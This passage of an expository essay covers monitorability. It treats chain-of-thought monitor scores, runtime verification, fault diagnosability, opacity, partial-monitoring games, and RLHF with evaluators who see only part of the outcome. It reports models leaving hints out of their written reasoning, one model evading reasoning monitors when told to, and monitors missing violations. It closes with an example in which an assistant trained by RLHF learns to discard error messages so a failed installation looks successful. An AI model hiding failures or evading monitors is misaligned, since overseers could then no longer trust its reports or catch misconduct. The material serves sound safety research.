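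The monitor can be useful even though most of its alarms are false. If a check prevents the harm from a bad run, checking after an alarm is worthwhile when that harm is more than about 12 times the cost of a check. Without an alarm, the harm must be more than about 9,900 times the cost, because only 10 of the 98,911 runs without an alarm are bad. The monitor therefore improves the decision about whether to check when the harm is between about 12 and 9,900 times the cost. Counting errors would be misleading, since the monitor makes 1,009 mistakes and one that never raised an alarm would make only 100.

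### What written reasoning reveals to a monitor

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other models to check this text for signs of misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system.

In 2025, Guan and colleagues introduced three kinds of evaluation, which *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) also uses:

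- Intervention evaluations add an influence, such as a hint, and test whether the monitor can find its effect in the reasoning.
- Process evaluations test whether the reasoning shows the steps needed to solve the task.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the reasoning predicts a property of the response, such as cheating on an impossible coding task.

A common score is the detection rate multiplied by the proportion of good cases that the monitor correctly passes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calls it g-mean² and averages it over tasks. The score doesn't depend on the base rate of bad runs. The monitor in the last example scores 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and a monitor with 99% detection and a 10% false alarm rate scores the same. If one run in a thousand is bad, 8.3% of the first monitor's alarms are true, compared with 1.0% of the second's.

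In intervention evaluations, a hint doesn't cause every correct answer that follows it. If a model solves 40% of questions without a hint and 80% with one, the hint caused at least half of the correct answers given with it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes the proportion of all correct answers given with a hint that the monitor flags, divides it by this minimum, and caps the result at 1. In this example, a monitor that flags 30% of them scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

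This score assumes that the monitor flags the right answers. The monitor could have flagged 60% of the successes the hint caused, or none of them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for this proportion. A monitor that flagged every response would also score 1, so the score needs a separate measure of false alarms.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a person can follow a model's reasoning (legibility) and whether that reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output (coverage). Several leading models scored highly on both. The method measures models' default behaviour, and Emmons and colleagues recommend separate stress tests for deliberate evasion.

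Reasoning that looks complete may still omit something that influenced the answer. Exame describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models received hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Exame also cites work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so the text may still contain evidence of it. Reasoning can therefore help a monitor even when it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

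OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures for the related quantity of controllability, or how often a model follows instructions to change its written reasoning. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), the rates were 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

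OpenAI stresses that its findings about Astra's ability to evade monitors come largely from tests that told it to evade them, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. According to Financial Express, Astra produced about half as many flags for more serious misalignment in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model is also harder to monitor. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the November 2026 system card for Astra's successor describes more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning.

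OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two proxies for monitorability, controllability and the ability to solve problems without writing anything down. The second matters because a model that needs no written steps may leave none for a monitor to read. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had objected that existing evaluations don't separate a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. The OpenAI researchers find that better text prediction and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, but call both proxies imperfect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* supports this caution with its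 finding that, across 12 models, the correlation between controllability and monitorability depended on the instruction given to the model and the evaluation used to measure monitorability.

To find out what an AI system's reasoning adds to monitoring, researchers compare monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. An ideal monitor can't do worse when it sees more, but real monitors can. Exame reports a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

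The actions still contained the evidence, but the monitor detected less of it. The system card doesn't explain why or give the number of records. Without the false-alarm rates, readers can't tell whether the monitor became worse at separating good records from bad or merely raised fewer alarms, both true and false. AISI warns that models from the same family may miss similar things. If they do, adding a second monitor from that family would help much less than the calculation for independent monitors suggests.

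## Whether a monitor can ever reach a verdict

The monitors in the last section made errors at some rate. A monitor that must never be wrong can give a verdict only when its observations rule out every other verdict, and for some rules they never can. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, studies which rules such a monitor can decide. In that field, monitorability is a yes-or-no property that depends on the rule and on what the monitor can observe, unlike the monitorability scores for written reasoning.

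### Never, eventually and infinitely often

A run is an infinite sequence of steps, and a property is a set of runs, namely those that satisfy some rule. No real system runs forever, but infinite runs are a convenient way to describe a program with no planned end. The monitor only ever sees a prefix, which is the first n steps of a run. After a prefix u, its verdict on a property is

- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the property;
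- false, if every infinite continuation of u violates it;
- undecided, if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

A verdict of true or false is final, because every continuation of a longer prefix also continues the shorter one.

Let X be an event such as a failed backup. Suppose for now that the monitor sees every event and that events can occur in any order.

| Property | Can the verdict become true? | Can the verdict become false? |
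|---|---|---|
| Never X | no | yes, at the first X |
| Eventually X | yes, at the first X | no |
| X infinitely often | no | no |

After 10,000 nights without X, a monitor still can't reach a verdict on "never X", because X could happen tomorrow. No finite prefix can ever decide "X infinitely often", because whatever has happened so far, X could occur every night from now on or never again.

"Never X" is a safety property, which means every run that violates it has a prefix after which the violation is certain. "Eventually X" is a co-safety property, which means every run that satisfies it has a prefix after which satisfaction is certain. "X infinitely often" is neither.

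People often unknowingly write requirements on which a monitor can never reach a verdict. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, give the example "every request is eventually granted". Adding a deadline solves the problem. "Every request is answered within 745 milliseconds" is a safety property, because it is violated as soon as the deadline passes without an answer. Another of their examples is the rule that the control program of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, must wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes. They think monitoring this rule might have saved lives.

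With deadlines, a verdict can also change just because time passes. In one of their examples, event a must occur within the first 10 seconds and event b must not occur within the first 20. If a occurs at 3 seconds and an irrelevant event at 7, the verdict is undecided at 7 seconds but true at 22, even if no further event has arrived. A monitor that recalculated its verdict only when it received an event would miss the change.

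### Three definitions of monitorability

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, compare several definitions of monitorability, including these three:

- A property is monitorable from a given prefix if some finite continuation of that prefix leads to a verdict of true or false.
- It is classically monitorable if it is monitorable from every prefix.
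- It is weakly monitorable if it is monitorable from at least one prefix.

Weak monitorability is the same as monitorability from the empty prefix, because every prefix continues it. A prefix is called ugly if no continuation of it leads to a verdict, so a property is classically monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes.

| Property | Weakly monitorable | Classically monitorable |
|---|---|---|
| Never X | yes | yes |
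| Eventually X | yes | yes |
| X infinitely often | no | no |
| X at the first step, and infinitely often | yes | no |
| X at the second step, or infinitely often | yes | no |
| Eventually X, or always Y | yes | yes |

For "X at the first step, and infinitely often", the verdict is false if the first step lacks X. If the first step has X, only "infinitely often" is left to decide, and no finite observation can decide it, so the prefix is ugly. This monitor is therefore worth running for one step and then switching off. For "X at the second step, or infinitely often", the verdict is true if X occurs at the second step. Otherwise, the monitor never reaches a verdict.

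Classical monitorability guarantees that a verdict always remains possible, but not that the monitor will reach one. For example, "eventually X, or always Y" is classically monitorable because X could occur after any prefix and make the property true. For the same reason, the verdict can never be false. If Y fails once and X never occurs, the run violates the property, but the monitor never reaches a verdict. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), uses this property to show that a monitorable property need not be a safety or a co-safety property.

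Terminology varies between papers. Grosen and colleagues call the classical definition "strong". A property is strongly monitorable from a prefix if it remains monitorable after every continuation of that prefix. This is a stricter requirement than the one Ferguson and colleagues use.

An algorithm can sometimes check whether a property is monitorable before anyone builds the monitor. According to Bollig, this check is PSPACE-complete for properties described by a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite runs. Grosen and colleagues study properties with deadlines, described by automata with clocks. If the automaton is deterministic, an algorithm can decide whether the property is monitorable and compute the shortest time before a verdict is possible. If it is nondeterministic, classical and weak monitorability are both undecidable, and no algorithm can compute the verdicts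 in general unless it also has an automaton for the runs that violate the property.

### Verdicts as knowledge

The monitors described so far observe every event and have no information about the system. Bollig drops both assumptions. His monitor has a model of the system's possible runs and observes only part of each step. Its verdict is true if every run in the model that is compatible with the observations satisfies the property, and false if every such run violates it. The monitor therefore gives a verdict exactly when it knows the answer, in the sense defined in the first section.

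A model of the system rules out some runs, which can let a monitor reach verdicts it couldn't reach otherwise. Suppose the backup program writes "disk full" when it runs out of space and never makes another copy. A monitor with this model can declare the property "there are infinitely many successful backups" false as soon as that line appears. If the disk can fill up at any time, the property is classically monitorable for this system, although it is not even weakly monitorable without the model.

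Partial observation can also prevent a monitor from ever reaching a verdict. Under full observation, "no backup ever has unnoticed corruption" is a safety property, so a monitor could detect any violation. But unnoticed corruption never appears in the log, so a monitor that sees only the log can never tell whether the property holds.

Both changes matter in one of Bollig's examples. A system waits for any length of time. Then either a hidden error occurs and the system shows a recovery signal from then on, or the system shows a success signal from then on and no error ever occurs. For the property "an error eventually occurs", the recovery signal makes the verdict true even though the monitor can't observe the error. The success signal makes the verdict false, but only if the monitor can use the fact that success rules out later errors.

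Including runs in the model that the real system cannot produce can only delay or prevent verdicts, because a verdict has to hold for more runs, whereas leaving out runs that it can produce may lead to false verdicts. A cautious modeller therefore includes too many runs, but this can make monitoring look more promising than it is. For example, "eventually X, or Z infinitely often" is monitorable in a model where X is always possible. If the real system never produces X, a more accurate model would show that monitoring is futile.

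To calculate its verdicts, the monitor has to keep track of every state the system might be in. This is like updating a belief without probabilities. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ such sets of states, so the monitor can be very large, but it is always finite. Bollig decides monitorability as follows:

1. Build a machine that reads the observations and records whether the observer knows that the property holds.
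2. Build another machine that records whether the observer knows that it fails.
3. Run both alongside a machine that follows only the observation sequences the system can produce.
4. Check that from every combined state they can reach, they can also reach one with a verdict.

The machines from the first two steps already form a monitor. Any verdict it gives is correct, even if the property is not monitorable, but in that case it may never reach one.

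Bollig's method also works for properties about knowledge, such as "whenever a fault occurs, the operator eventually knows it". But each knowledge operator nested inside another can make the construction exponentially larger. For systems with clocks, such questions quickly become undecidable when knowledge operators are added.

### When the observations are noisy

Observations can also change between the system and the monitor. Ferguson and colleagues mention messages from a Mars rover that sometimes arrive out of order, and drones that lose some of their telemetry. They model four basic kinds of noise, in which an entry is lost, replaced with another value, swapped with its neighbour, or duplicated.

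They call a verdict trustworthy if, whenever the received sequence leads to it, the sent sequence would have too. This definition gives the following results for "eventually X".

| Noise | Is "true" trustworthy? | Is "undecided" trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|
| An entry disappears | yes | no |
| Another value replaces an entry | no | no |
| Two neighbours swap places | yes | yes |
| An entry appears twice | yes | yes |

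If entries can disappear, an X in the received log must have been in the original, but the absence of an X proves little. If noise can replace values, the X could be an error. Ferguson and colleagues call a property immune to a kind of noise if the noise never changes the verdict, which is true exactly when all three verdicts are trustworthy. "Eventually X" is immune to swaps and repetitions, but "X happens before Y" is not immune to swaps.

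When a verdict is not trustworthy, the monitor can require more evidence. If noise may have replaced up to l entries, a monitor that has to be certain that X occurred at least k times should wait for k + l reports of X. For instance, if at most two entries are false, three reports of a failure prove that at least one failure occurred. Ferguson and colleagues show that waiting for k + l reports is the least demanding rule that works among those that can be written in the same temporal logic. For a finished log, fewer than k reports of X imply fewer than k + l occurrences, by the same reasoning.

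The rule requires a limit on the total number of false entries. If noise can replace any number of entries, the monitor cannot be certain, however many reports it receives. If the monitor knows only how often noise replaces an entry, it can calculate probabilities, as in the last section, but it cannot reach a verdict in the sense used here.

Limits on one kind of noise can imply limits on another. Two replacements can have the same effect as a swap of neighbours, so a conclusion that holds despite any two replacements also holds despite any one such swap.

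A monitor can establish more from two channels with different kinds of noise than from either alone. Suppose a system sends the same series of readings over both channels, and each delivers A, B, C as the first three. One channel may have swapped one pair of adjacent readings, and the other may have replaced one reading.

- The swapping channel alone allows the original to have begun with A, B, C, with B, A, C or with A, C, B. It also allows A and B followed by another reading, if the third and fourth swapped places.
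- The replacing channel requires at least two of the three received readings to be in their original positions. This rules out B, A, C and A, C, B.

The first two readings must therefore have been A and B, which the monitor could not have established from either channel alone. The third is still uncertain, because one channel may have swapped it with the fourth and the other may have replaced it. Ferguson and colleagues prove more generally that if both channels deliver the same series of mutually exclusive readings, all but the last are certain.

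### Whether every fault comes to light

Monitorability is too weak a requirement for a monitor meant to catch faults. "No backup is ever corrupt" is monitorable from the original backup log, because an "error" line could appear on any night and show that the claim is false. But if the program misses a corruption, the monitor may never detect it.

Sampath and colleagues introduced diagnosability in 1995, according to Bollig. A system is diagnosable with delay D if, whenever a fault occurs, the observer knows D steps later that one has occurred. A monitor for such a system can detect every fault within D steps without raising a false alarm.

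A system is not diagnosable with delay D if two of its runs give the same observations up to step k + D, but one has a fault at step k and the other has no fault up to step k + D. An observer of the faulty run cannot tell by step k + D that a fault has occurred, because the observations also fit the run without one.

A computer can search for a faulty run and a fault-free run that produce the same observations by running two copies of the model side by side. Only one copy may have a fault, and the copies may move only if both produce the same observation. If they can continue for D steps after the fault, detecting it can take more than D steps. If they can reach a loop after the fault, it may stay hidden forever. A model with n states has at most n² pairs of states, so this search takes polynomial time.

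The following invented system has two states and two sensors, the backup log and a thermometer on the disk. The disk can begin to fail on any night, after which all its copies are corrupt, but the program never detects this.

| State | Event | Log line | Temperature | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | ordinary night | done | normal | Healthy |
| Healthy | disk begins to fail | done | normal | Failing |
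| Failing | corrupt copy | done | high | Failing |

Both copies of the model start in the healthy state. On the night the fault occurs, one copy moves to the failing state and the other stays healthy. Both produce "done" and a normal temperature that night. On the next night, the failing copy must show a high temperature and the healthy copy a normal one, so they can't move together. The search ends there, and the system is diagnosable with a delay of one step.

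Without the thermometer, both copies produce "done" every night, so the pair "failing, healthy" can continue forever and the observer cannot detect the fault however long it waits. With the thermometer but no log, the delay would still be one step.

Removing a signal does not always hide the fault. In another of Bollig's examples, a sensor shows the signal p at every step until a fault occurs, shows p once more after the fault, and then shows r forever. If the observer can't see r, the blank readings it gets instead reveal the fault just as quickly, because a healthy system never produces blanks. But if the observer doesn't notice blank readings, it can't distinguish the faulty system from a healthy one whose next signal has not arrived yet. When r is hidden, the fault is therefore diagnosable only if the observer can count steps, a detail that an earlier section listed as a common source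 of modelling mistakes.

There may also be no limit on the delay. Suppose that after a fault the sensor can continue to show p for any finite number of steps, but must eventually switch to r. Every fault is then eventually detected, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every run. This can happen only because the model excludes the run in which the sensor never switches. If a finite-state model allows every infinite path through its states, eventual detection implies a fixed limit on the delay.

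A single observer can detect faults within D steps if and only if it can confirm their absence with the same delay. If the system has had no fault, the observer knows at each step that there was none up to D steps ago. In the disk example, a normal temperature tonight proves that the disk had not begun to fail by last night.

The equivalence fails when several observers do not share what they see. Suppose each fault sets off one of two alarms one step later, and one observer can hear only the first alarm while the other can hear only the second. One of them then always learns of the fault, but neither can ever confirm that no fault has occurred, because the other may have heard an alarm.

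### Detecting a fault and preventing a violation

A diagnosis may arrive too late to prevent harm. *On Observability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) studies supervisors that block events before they happen. A supervisor sees some events and can block some, and those it can block are called controllable. Let L be the set of all finite event sequences the system can produce, and let K be the set of permitted ones. Every beginning of a permitted sequence must also be permitted.

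Lin and Wonham call K observable if the following holds for any two sequences s and s′ in K that look the same to the supervisor, and for any controllable event a:

if sa is in K and s′a is in L, then s′a is in K.

This applies the first section's constraint on policies to blocking. If an event were permitted after one of two indistinguishable sequences and forbidden after the other, the supervisor would have to block a permitted event or allow a forbidden one. K must also be controllable, meaning that no event outside the supervisor's control can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. A supervisor that allows exactly the sequences in K exists if and only if K is observable and controllable.

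"Observable" has a weaker meaning here than in Cartesian frames, because Lin and Wonham's condition concerns only one policy, which allows permitted events and blocks forbidden ones.

In the disk example with the thermometer, suppose a program can delete the old copy on the night it makes a new one, but is allowed to do so only if the disk has not begun to fail. This rule is not observable in Lin and Wonham's sense, because the log and the thermometer reading are the same on the night the fault occurs as on any ordinary night, but deletion is forbidden on that night and permitted on the others. The fault is diagnosable one step later, when the old copy may already be gone.

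If the program instead waits to delete until the next night's temperature reading, the supervisor can enforce the rule that no deletion may follow a new copy from a failing disk. By then the supervisor can determine whether the disk was healthy when it wrote the copy. This works because deletion can wait as long as the diagnosis takes. Diagnosability is not enough if the action can't wait, or if there is no limit on how long diagnosis may take.

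When the condition fails, a stricter supervisor can still prevent harm by also blocking some permitted behaviour. In this example it could block every deletion, but the disk would then fill up. The supervisor can't prevent the disk from failing, because that event is not controllable, so it couldn't enforce a rule against disk failure even with perfect sensors.

### Keeping a fact hidden

Sometimes the designer wants to keep an event secret from the observer. A system is opaque with respect to a secret event if the observer never knows that the event has occurred. At every step of every run with the secret event, there must be another run that has given the same observations so far and in which the event has not occurred. The disk without a thermometer is opaque with respect to the fault. In Bollig's example, a system's users may see general activity, such as logins and access to public files,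 but must never be sure that someone opened a confidential file.

A system is not diagnosable if some faults can stay hidden, but it is opaque only if all of them do. The original backup log is neither diagnosable nor opaque with respect to corruption, because it reveals some corruptions and not others.

This difference also makes opacity harder to check. An algorithm can refute diagnosability by finding one pair of matching runs, but to refute opacity it has to find an observation sequence for which every compatible run contains the secret, so it has to track sets of possible states. Deciding opacity is PSPACE-complete, while the diagnosability test takes polynomial time.

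Opacity as defined so far only prevents the observer from learning that the secret has occurred. The observer may still learn that it has not occurred, which would be unacceptable if the secret concerned a person's health. Two-sided opacity prevents the observer from learning either. Suppose a secret event may happen on the second day or not at all, and nothing the observer sees depends on it. The system is opaque, but not in the two-sided sense, because on the first day the observer knows that the event has not happened yet. If the event could also happen on the first day, the system would satisfy both definitions.

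Both definitions ignore probability, so a system can be opaque even if what an observer sees makes them 99.9% sure of the secret. For practical privacy, one would also want a limit on how much the observer's belief can change.

### Properties that compare several runs

Opacity is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of a whole set of runs. A run with the secret is acceptable only if the system has another run that looks the same but lacks the secret. By contrast, "never X" is true or false of each run by itself.

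Some hyperproperties can be monitored in much the same way as "never X". Suppose a program must give the same output for the same input. Two runs with the same input and different outputs prove a violation, if the monitor has a record of the earlier run. The monitor cannot confirm that the program satisfies the property while new runs may still come.

Opacity has the form "for every run, there is another run such that ...". *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) discusses a version in which the secret is whether a run started in a secret state. Every run must have the same public output as some run that started in a public state. A monitor that only collects runs can never prove a violation, because a matching run may still arrive, and it can't prove that the property holds, because the next run may have no match.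 Hyperproperties that combine "for every run" with "there is a run" in this way are in general not monitorable without further knowledge of the system.

Bollig's results differ because his algorithm has a complete model of the system, so it can decide opacity by searching the model for the matching run. A monitor without a complete model has to wait for the system to produce that run.

As a compromise, Chalupa and colleagues give the monitor a generator, a function that constructs runs for comparison. For the opacity example, the generator must produce at least all the runs that could start in a public state, because leaving out real runs could cause false alarms. If none of the generated runs matches the public output of an observed run, the observed run certainly violates opacity. If one does match, the monitor can't reach a verdict, because the generator may also produce runs that the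 real system cannot.

Other hyperproperties compare the observed run with an ideal one that the system does not have to produce. One example is linearizability, a standard requirement for data that several programs use at once. The results of their operations must be the same as if the operations had happened one at a time, in some order that respects which operations finished before others began. Suppose one program puts the number 1 into a queue. After it finishes, a second program puts in 2, and then a third takes out the next number and gets 2. No permitted order gives this result, because 1 entered the queue first and so must leave first. If the two insertions had overlapped, the queue could have received 2 first, and the result would be acceptable.

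This property also has the form "for every run, there is another run", but a monitor can detect violations of it. A finite record of operations can be ordered in only finitely many ways, so the monitor can construct and check every order instead of waiting for the system to produce one. Chalupa and colleagues use a generator to restrict the search to legal orders. In their experiments, generators also helped monitors detect violations faster for some hyperproperties that could be checked without them.

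## What can be learned from feedback that does not show the outcome

A monitor that judges a single run can use only what it observes in that run, but a learner can combine many runs to estimate averages that it couldn't get from any single observation. Some averages remain unknown however much data the learner collects, and we can use linear algebra to determine which ones.

Even many nights of backup logs, for instance, aren't enough to work out how common unnoticed corruption is. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the proportions of nights with a sound backup, a noticed corruption and an unnoticed one. The share of "done" lines gives only the sum x₁ + x₃, and the share of "error" lines gives x₂.

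In general, suppose a vector x describes the world and unlimited feedback reveals Mx, where M is a known matrix. Two descriptions give the same feedback if and only if their difference d satisfies Md = 0, which means d is in the kernel of M, written ker M. The feedback therefore determines a weighted sum c · x exactly when c · d = 0 for every d in the kernel. For the log, the kernel contains the multiples of (1, 0, −1). Adding one of these to x replaces sound backups with unnoticed corruptions, or the reverse.

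Outside knowledge can rule out some of these differences. If the designer knows that the check misses 40% of corruptions, and the log has an error line on 6% of nights, they can infer that corruption went unnoticed on another 4%, for a total corruption rate of 10%.

### Learning while acting

Partial monitoring applies this idea to a learner that has to act while it learns, and whose actions affect what it observes. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) describes it as a game of T rounds. An adversary secretly chooses the outcomes for all rounds in advance. In each round, the learner picks an action, and the action and outcome together determine a loss and some feedback. The learner knows the loss and feedback for every combination of action and outcome, but it observes only the feedback, not the outcome or the loss.

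The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single action. The theory concerns how fast regret must grow for the best possible learner when the outcomes are least favourable.

Lattimore and Szepesvári use a simplified spam filter as an example.

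| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as spam | 0 | 1 | none |
| Let through | 1 | 0 | none |
| Say "don't know" | c | c | whether it was spam |

To find the best action, the learner has to estimate the differences between the actions' losses. A game is globally observable if feedback from all the actions together is enough to do this. For any two actions a and b that can be optimal, there must be numbers v(k, f), one for each action k and feedback f, such that for every outcome i

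Σ v(k, F(k, i)) = L(a, i) − L(b, i),

where the sum runs over all actions k, F is the feedback table and L is the loss table. The learner can then give every action some chance, look up v for the action it took and the feedback it received, and divide by that action's probability. The average of these figures is the difference in loss.

In the spam game, marking a message as spam loses 1 less than letting it through if it is spam, and 1 more if it isn't. Setting v to −1 for "don't know, spam", to 1 for "don't know, not spam" and to 0 otherwise gives these differences, so the game is globally observable.

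Local observability is stricter because it limits which actions the learner may use to collect information. Two actions are neighbours if each is optimal for some range of outcome frequencies and the two ranges share a border. The learner must be able to estimate the difference between any two neighbours using only actions that are optimal on their shared border. These two conditions sort all finite games into four classes.

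| Class | Condition | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | no two actions are neighbours | 0 |
| Easy | locally observable | √T, up to logarithms |
| Hard | globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | not globally observable | T |

The class of the spam game depends on c, the loss from saying "don't know". If c is above one half, "don't know" is never optimal, because the better of marking everything and letting everything through loses at most one half per message on average. Marking and letting through are neighbours, and they are equally good when half of all messages are spam. The learner can compare them only by saying "don't know", which is worse than both there, so the game is hard.

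A rough calculation shows why regret grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds. If the learner says "don't know" m times, it loses an amount proportional to m, and its estimate of the spam rate is off by about 1/√m. Acting on that estimate can lose about T/√m over all the rounds. The total loss is smallest when m is about T^(2/3), which makes the total grow as T^(2/3) too.

If c is between 0 and one half, "don't know" is optimal when the proportion of spam is between c and 1 − c. It is now a neighbour of each of the other actions, which are no longer neighbours of each other. The learner can compare "don't know" with either neighbour by using "don't know", so the game is easy. When two neighbours are hard to tell apart, their losses are almost the same, so trying the wrong one adds little loss. As *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) explains, the extra loss from gathering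 information is then at most proportional to the remaining error. If that error is about 1/√t after t rounds, the extra losses add up to about 2√T over T rounds.

At c = ½, "don't know" is optimal only when exactly half of the messages are spam, and then it ties with both other actions. Earlier classifications left out games with such "degenerate" actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification, and by their theorem this game is easy, because "don't know" provides the needed information where the other two actions tie. At c = 0 the game is trivial, because the learner can always say "don't know" and lose nothing.

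Removing the "don't know" option makes the game hopeless. The learner then receives no feedback, so on average it marks the same number k of the T messages whether all of them are spam or none are. Its regret is T − k in the first case and k in the second, so it is at least T/2 in one of them. Over a million messages, that is at least 500,000, compared with about 10,000 in a hard game and 1,000 in an easy one, ignoring constants.

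*Online Ranking with Top-1 Feedback* (2014) gives a more practical example of a hard game. A system ranks several items but learns only whether the top item was relevant. It can learn about every item by putting each one first in turn, so the game is globally observable for a loss that adds up the ranks of the relevant items. But this requires showing some bad rankings, and the game is not locally observable. By contrast, *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) notes that the framework also covers ordinary bandit problems, in which the learner sees the loss of the action it took. These are easy games when there are at least two neighbouring actions.

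"Observable" here describes what a learner can estimate over many rounds, whereas in Cartesian frames and supervisory control it describes what a single choice can depend on. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) still assumes global observability.

### An evaluator who sees only part of the result

In partial monitoring, the learner knows how bad each action is for each outcome. Developers who train AI systems on human preferences do not know this and have to estimate it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of behaviour, a learner fits a reward function to their choices, and further training produces a policy with a high reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if the policy has access to the whole state but the evaluator sees only part of it.

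First suppose that the evaluator sees everything. They compare two trajectories, which are sequences of states, and choose s over s′ with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

G is the return, and β measures how reliably the evaluator chooses the better trajectory. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. For example, if β = 1 and the evaluator chooses s over another trajectory 73% of the time, the return of s is higher by about 1. With enough comparisons, the learner can therefore find the return function up to a constant, which does not change which policy is best.

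An evaluator who sees only a sequence of observations o forms a belief B(s | o) about the trajectory s and compares expected returns. Lang and colleagues collect these beliefs in a matrix B with one row for each observation sequence and one column for each trajectory. The expected return after o is the entry for o in BG, where G is the vector of trajectory returns. The beliefs can be any probability distributions and don't have to follow Bayes' rule.

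Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if they were based on the trajectories themselves. If an observation function O determines what the evaluator sees, the learner infers the return

G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s))

up to a constant. Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average of G_obs. Training on the inferred return maximises J_obs, which measures how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues show that the problem extends to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

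### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A policy can raise J_obs by making bad results look better or by making good results look as good as they are. Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes on a trajectory by two errors, of which at least one is always zero:

- the overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G);
- the underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

Deceptive inflation and overjustification both describe a policy relative to a reference policy, using overestimation and underestimation errors averaged over each policy's trajectories. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return J are both lower. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

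Overjustification can be harmful even though it makes the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could report last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser learns more about that work, but they have no time left to plan the next steps, which would have been more useful.

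Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF can fail only in these two ways if the observations are deterministic. Let π* be a policy with the highest J but not the highest J_obs, and let π be one with the highest J_obs but not the highest J. Then π shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*. The proof takes three steps:

1. On every trajectory, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives the same equation with J_obs − J on the right.
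2. Compared with π*, the policy π has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger for π.
3. The average of E⁺ − E⁻ is therefore also larger for π, so either its overestimation error is higher or its underestimation error is lower.

In the first case, π also has a higher J_obs, so it shows deceptive inflation, and in the second it also has a lower J, so it shows overjustification. The converse fails, as Lang and colleagues show with an example of a policy that looks better than it is but is still the best available. Even if an evaluator was too optimistic, then, training may still have chosen the right policy.

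### An installation with hidden errors

In one example, an AI assistant installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (software for running programs on the card) normally, or try to install it with an added instruction that discards error messages. The evaluator sees only the log, where a successful installation leaves the same message with or without that instruction.

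Installing the drivers adds 1 to the return. Installing CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails, and hiding a failure subtracts another r. Let p be the probability that the CUDA installation succeeds. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator assigns probability h to the assistant having hidden a failure and 1 − h to it having stopped after the drivers. The returns below use r = 1, the value in Lang and colleagues' main experiments.

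| Policy after installing the drivers | True return, p = 0.5 | Apparent return, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | True return, p = 0.1 | Apparent return, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When p = 0.5, the best policy is to install CUDA and log any errors, but hiding the errors looks better to the evaluator. The two policies differ only when the installation fails. A logged failure has a return of −4. A hidden failure has a true return of −5, but the evaluator values its log at −2 because they think the assistant may simply have stopped. RLHF therefore produces the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation with an average overestimation error of 1.5.

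Hiding looks better than logging whenever h is below 5/(5 + r), which is 5/6 here. In Lang and colleagues' simulations with different values of h and r, the learned policy changed exactly at this threshold.

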